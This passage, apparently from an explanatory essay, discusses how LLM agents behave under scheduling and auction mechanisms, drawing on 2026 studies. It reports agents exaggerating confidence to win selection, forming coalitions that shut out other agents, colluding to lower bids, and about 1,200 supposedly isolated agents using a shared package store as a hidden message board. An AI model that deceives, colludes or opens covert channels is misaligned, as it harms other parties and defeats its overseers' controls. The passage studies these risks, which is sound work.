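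The deadline is therefore a poor substitute for a claim of urgency, because a scheduler that always served the agent with the least time left would give turns to agents that could no longer use them.

The low bids have other possible explanations. The rules didn't let agents request more time than they had left, so an agent with no time couldn't make a useful bid. Some GLM-5.3 agents in that position also wrote that they were probably being tested on whether they would invent one. They might behave differently if they didn't expect anyone to grade them.

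The reports that agents received between tasks may also have mattered. After each task, a language model listed the strategies that had failed to complete it and told the agent not to use them again. No model completed any of the first round of tasks, so an agent that had bid high for early turns would have learned that this was a mistake.

Winning bids tended to rise during a run. Between the first and last quarters of the run, the median winning bid rose from 350 to 625 credits for GLM-5.3, from 300 to 875 for Kimi K3, and from 750 to 1,000 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Saved credits keep their value under karma, but here they expire at the end of each task, so an agent has little reason to save them once the task is nearly over.

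Rising bids eventually reach a limit. In two of the printed negotiations, a pair of Kimi K3 agents both bid the maximum of 1,000, so the bids, like wartime A-1 ratings, no longer showed which job was more urgent. The group fell back on a rule it had agreed earlier. The shorter job went first, and if that didn't settle the order, the job with the nearer deadline went first.

Agents with more to spend also got priority more often. In another test, one of the five agents started each task with 1,500 credits instead of 1,000. With GPT-5.6 Luna, this agent won first place in 73% of the 64 rounds it took part in. With GLM-5.3, it won 34% of rounds, still well above the 20% that an equal split would give. It won 45% while it still had most of its credits, but only 11% when it had less than a third of them left.

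### Promises and reputation

Some agents traded favours as well as bidding in the auction. In one run, a GLM-5.3 agent gave up first place in return for another agent's promise of support the next time they tied. They tied in the next round, each bidding 350 credits for 240 seconds, and the second agent wrote in its private reasoning that it kept its promise in full. But in its messages that round it asked to go first again, so it may have tried to get out of the deal before honouring it.

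Promises like this appeared in 13% to 21% of rounds with Opus 5, Kimi K3 and the two GLM models, in 4% with gpt-oss-120b, and never with the other three. Opus 5 agents also talked about their reputation in 30% of rounds. Giving GPT-5.6 Luna more time to reason didn't lead it to make promises or form coalitions.

GLM-5.3 agents traded favours and formed coalitions only when they could remember earlier rounds. With memory, they traded favours in 18% of rounds and formed coalitions in 27%. An agent that forgets each round can't repay a favour or hold a broken promise against anyone.

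The instructions encouraged the institutions that *SCARCE* describes as spontaneous. The program that summarised old rounds was instructed to preserve promises about the future, references to the past and agreed rules for breaking ties, and to drop most of the rest. The agents were also told to study past rounds for what persuaded the others. Nobody told them to form alliances, but they might have formed fewer with a less selective memory.

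Taking turns is harmless if it only settles ties. In the two-agent example, honest agents that alternate whenever their claims are equal still get an average yield of 4.5. If they alternate in every round, regardless of urgency, the yield falls to 3, the same as with a coin toss. The GLM-5.3 agents' deal covered only exact ties, but more rounds become ties as bids cluster at the maximum.

Favours can also hurt agents outside the arrangement. The judges found coalitions that favoured a member over an outsider with a similar request in 2% of rounds for Opus 5, 3% for Kimi K3 and 6% for GLM-5.2. But as runs went on, agents often dropped these alliances and returned to outbidding each other.

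The researchers haven't established whether these institutions improved or worsened the use of the computer. Comparing the results with those of a central scheduler would help answer that.

### Helping an ally jump the queue

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied alliances in a simpler setting. Several agents competed for a limited supply of cheap time on GPUs, the chips that run most AI programs. An agent could change the order of the queue by paying a fee for a guarantee. Huang and colleagues found that two agents could start helping each other through the queue faster while delaying the rest, although nobody had told them to cooperate.

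Adding a third agent to the two-agent example shows how much this can matter. With honest claims, at least one of the three agents has urgency 9 in 37 of 64 rounds, and the average loss avoided per round is 5.625, or 1.875 for each agent. Suppose instead that two allies are honest with each other but always put the third agent last. The average loss avoided falls to 4.5. Each ally's share rises by 0.375 to 2.25, while the third agent's falls to zero.

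A fee for each jump can limit the damage. Going first saves an ally 1 if its urgency is 1 and 9 if its urgency is 9. With a fee between those amounts, the allies would pay only when one of them had urgency 9. If all three agents had claimed honestly, the third could be ahead of that ally only if it also had urgency 9 and had won the tie, so the jump wouldn't reduce the yield. The third agent would still lose more than its share of ties.

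Huang and colleagues varied the fee and also tried warnings. They report that telling agents to behave fairly or avoid collusion was often not enough when the agents could still gain by exploiting the rules and nothing enforced the instruction. They argue that greater capability may make such exploitation worse. The results from *SCARCE* fit this, since the agents that formed coalitions all used recent, powerful models, but those models differ from the others in ways besides capability.

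### Do agents understand when honesty pays?

Mechanisms such as the pivot payment make honesty the best strategy, but they only work if agents recognise this or act as though they did. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on claims of confidence. When these claims decide who gets a scarce place, they create the same problem as claims of urgency.

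Six agents each found a web source for a query and stated how confident they were, from 0 to 1, that the source was relevant. A coordinator selected the two with the highest confidence. The researchers then kept each agent's source and evidence the same and asked it to state its confidence again under different payoffs.

| What the agent gained from | Average rise in stated confidence | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff for selection |
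|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% |
| Being selected | 0.218 | 95.8% |
| Being selected and being accurate | 0.070 | 51.6% |

A reward for accuracy reduced exaggeration but didn't stop it. The reward falls with the square of the exaggeration, so a small exaggeration reduces it very little. Suppose an agent's true confidence is 0.6 and its only rival reports 0.7. By reporting 0.8, the agent loses 0.2² = 0.04 of the accuracy reward. If being selected is worth 0.5, it gains 0.46 overall.

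Zhou and colleagues designed a payment with four parts to remove this gain:

1. The agent gives back the value of being selected.
2. The platform checks a random sample of all the sources, whether selected or not, and rewards a selected agent if its source proves relevant. It scales the reward up to make up for the sources it doesn't check.
3. The agent makes a pivot payment for displacing others.
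4. The platform rewards accurate confidence in the sources it checks, again scaled up.

In the example, the agent now returns the 0.5. It expects a reward of 0.6 for a relevant source but loses 0.7 for displacing its rival. That is a net loss of 0.1, plus the 0.04 for inaccuracy, so honesty is its best choice.

The agents then received a tool that listed the expected payoff of each possible report without marking the highest. Under the four-part payment, only 0.8% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff. Under a simpler rule, which cancels the value of selection and rewards accuracy but leaves out the other two parts, 2.1% crossed. But selection matched what honest reports would have produced in 92.5% of queries under the simpler rule, compared with 85.5% under the four-part payment. The four-part payment's extra incentive came with extra complexity, and agents found the best report less often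 under it.

When agents had the same tool but no correction for the value of selection, 75.3% crossed the cutoff, compared with 51.6% without the tool. The tests weren't identical, but the result suggests that better arithmetic makes agents follow the payoffs more closely, whether they favour honesty or lying. The agents worked without the tool only under the flawed payoffs, so the experiment doesn't show that they would discover the value of honesty without it.

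A scheduler would find it hard to use this payment for urgency. The platform can check later whether a web page was relevant, but it often can't check what an agent would have lost by waiting. The platform also has to know what selection is worth. When that value was off by 5% in Zhou and colleagues' simulations, the four-part payment matched the honest selection only 46.5% of the time, and the simpler rule about 15%. When the platform checked only 10% of sources, it checked none in more than half of the rounds, and the variance of payments was 15 to 30 times as high as with full checking.

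*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* tested agents under harder conditions, with no tool and no hint about whether honesty was best. Five agents ranked five possible partners, knowing everyone's true preferences and the matching rule. In a comparable earlier experiment, 45–55% of people reported their preferences honestly under deferred acceptance, a rule under which lying never helps the side that submits rankings. Under EADA, a variant under which lying can sometimes help, 65–70% did. The language-model agents were substantially more honest than people under both rules.

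However, the agents weren't consistently more honest under rules that make honesty the best strategy. Top trading cycles, another rule under which lying never helps, didn't always produce more honest rankings than EADA, under which lying sometimes can help. If the agents had told the truth because they understood the incentives, we would expect them to be more honest under top trading cycles. Much of their honesty may have been habit, and although that habit is convenient for a designer, it could disappear if training rewarded agents for winning.

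The formal rules worked better than letting the agents talk. A matching is stable if no two parties would both prefer each other to their current partners. Deferred acceptance produced stable matchings in at least 86% of trials in every version of the experiment. When the agents negotiated freely in randomly chosen pairs, no more than 60% of trials did in any version.

### Drivers that read the rules

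Agents may respond better to a rule if someone explains it to them. The European Union's Platform Work Directive requires ride-hailing companies to explain in plain language how their automated systems make decisions. Wang and Fielbaum (2026), in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, simulated 500 drivers in Manhattan, each guided by a language model that tried to maximise the driver's income. The platform offered idle drivers money to move to areas short of cars. Drivers declined about 80% of these offers without an explanation of the rules, and about 25% with one.

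The effect on everybody else depended on how the platform chose where to send drivers. One policy reacted to requests that had just gone unserved, and the other used a forecast. Explaining the rules reduced the platform's profit by 3.7% under the reactive policy and left it unchanged under the forecasting policy. When only some drivers used an AI agent, they mostly took fares from the others under the reactive policy. Under the forecasting policy, they served passengers who would otherwise have gone without a ride.

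The drivers in this simulation made no claims about urgency, so the simulation tests how agents respond to a rule, not how honest they are. It does support publishing a mechanism's rules when an agent's best response also benefits others. If the rules contain a loophole, though, an agent that reads them may find it. Wang and Fielbaum add that research on matching rules found more dishonest rankings as the rules became more complex, which is a reason to keep rules simple.

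### Agents that lower their bids together

Bidders can also cooperate at the seller's expense. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) divided a resource among agents in proportion to their bids. An agent whose bid is 30% of the total gets 30% of the resource, and every agent pays what it bid.

Suppose two agents each value the whole resource at 2. In equilibrium, each bids 0.5 and gets half the resource, worth 1, for a net gain of 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half and gains 0.9. But either agent could gain more by raising its bid alone, so the low bids aren't an equilibrium in a single round.

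Agents told to maximise their gain in the current round settled on the equilibrium. Yao and colleagues then set up ten-round games, explained the benefit of low bids and suggested how to signal cooperation and punish a partner that didn't cooperate. The agents brought their bids down together. One agent bid 0.1 while its partner bid 0.2, so it got only a third of the resource. It kept its bid at 0.1, reasoning that it was still better off than before and that its partner would probably follow. The instructions had practically described this plan, so the experiment shows that the agents could collude, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would think of it themselves.

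Lower bids distort the division only if they change the ratio between the bids. Suppose two agents have urgencies of 9 and 1, and each knows the other's. In equilibrium, they bid 0.81 and 0.09, so the more urgent one gets 90% of the resource. If both divide their bids by ten, it still gets 90%, and only the seller loses. But if they match each other's bids, each gets half. Their combined value from the resource then falls from 8.2 to 5, the same as they would get on average by tossing a coin for all of it.

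Yao and colleagues found that the agents tended towards this second kind of cooperation. When their valuations were close, the agents often treated them as equal and referred to fairness in their reasoning, but they abruptly returned to pursuing their own interests when the gap was large.

The agents cooperated only when they could see each other's bids. In groups of more than two, they failed to cooperate when they could see only the total, even though an agent needs only the total to calculate its own payoff. They acted somewhat erratically. A scheduler could therefore make collusion harder by keeping individual bids secret, but it couldn't count on the agents reaching the equilibrium. The agents in *SCARCE* had much better conditions for collusion, since they could see every bid and exchange private messages.

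### What do private messages do to a mechanism's guarantees?

The proof that honesty is best under a pivot payment assumes that agents act alone, and Zhou and colleagues' guarantee does not cover collusion either. *SCARCE* warns that such guarantees may not hold once agents can talk privately and remember what they said. It describes two agents that agree to alternate and compares their agreement to bid rotation, a scheme in which supposed competitors take turns winning.

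The two-agent example shows why both memory and communication matter. When both agents report their urgency honestly under pivot payments, they keep 3 of the average yield of 4.5 and pay the rest. If they instead compare their urgencies in private and the less urgent one stays out of the auction, the other has no competitor and pays nothing. They keep the full 4.5 if their private messages are honest.

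But the allies can't verify each other's private messages either, so each gains by exaggerating. If both do, they keep only 3, no more than if they had bid honestly against each other. Two strangers who meet once therefore have little to gain from this scheme. Allies that remember past rounds can do better, because each can drop a partner that claims to be urgent too often. Reputation can therefore help agents cheat the seller as well as honour their promises.

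Forbidding private messages may not stop agents from coordinating. *SCARCE* cites an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation used a shared store of software packages as a message board. They invented labels such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared files and pressed each other to keep earlier commitments.

Guarantees like the one Lin and colleagues proved for laboratories sharing an instrument are more robust, because they hold even if all the other agents conspire in private. They do require the scheduler to know which accounts belong to which agent.
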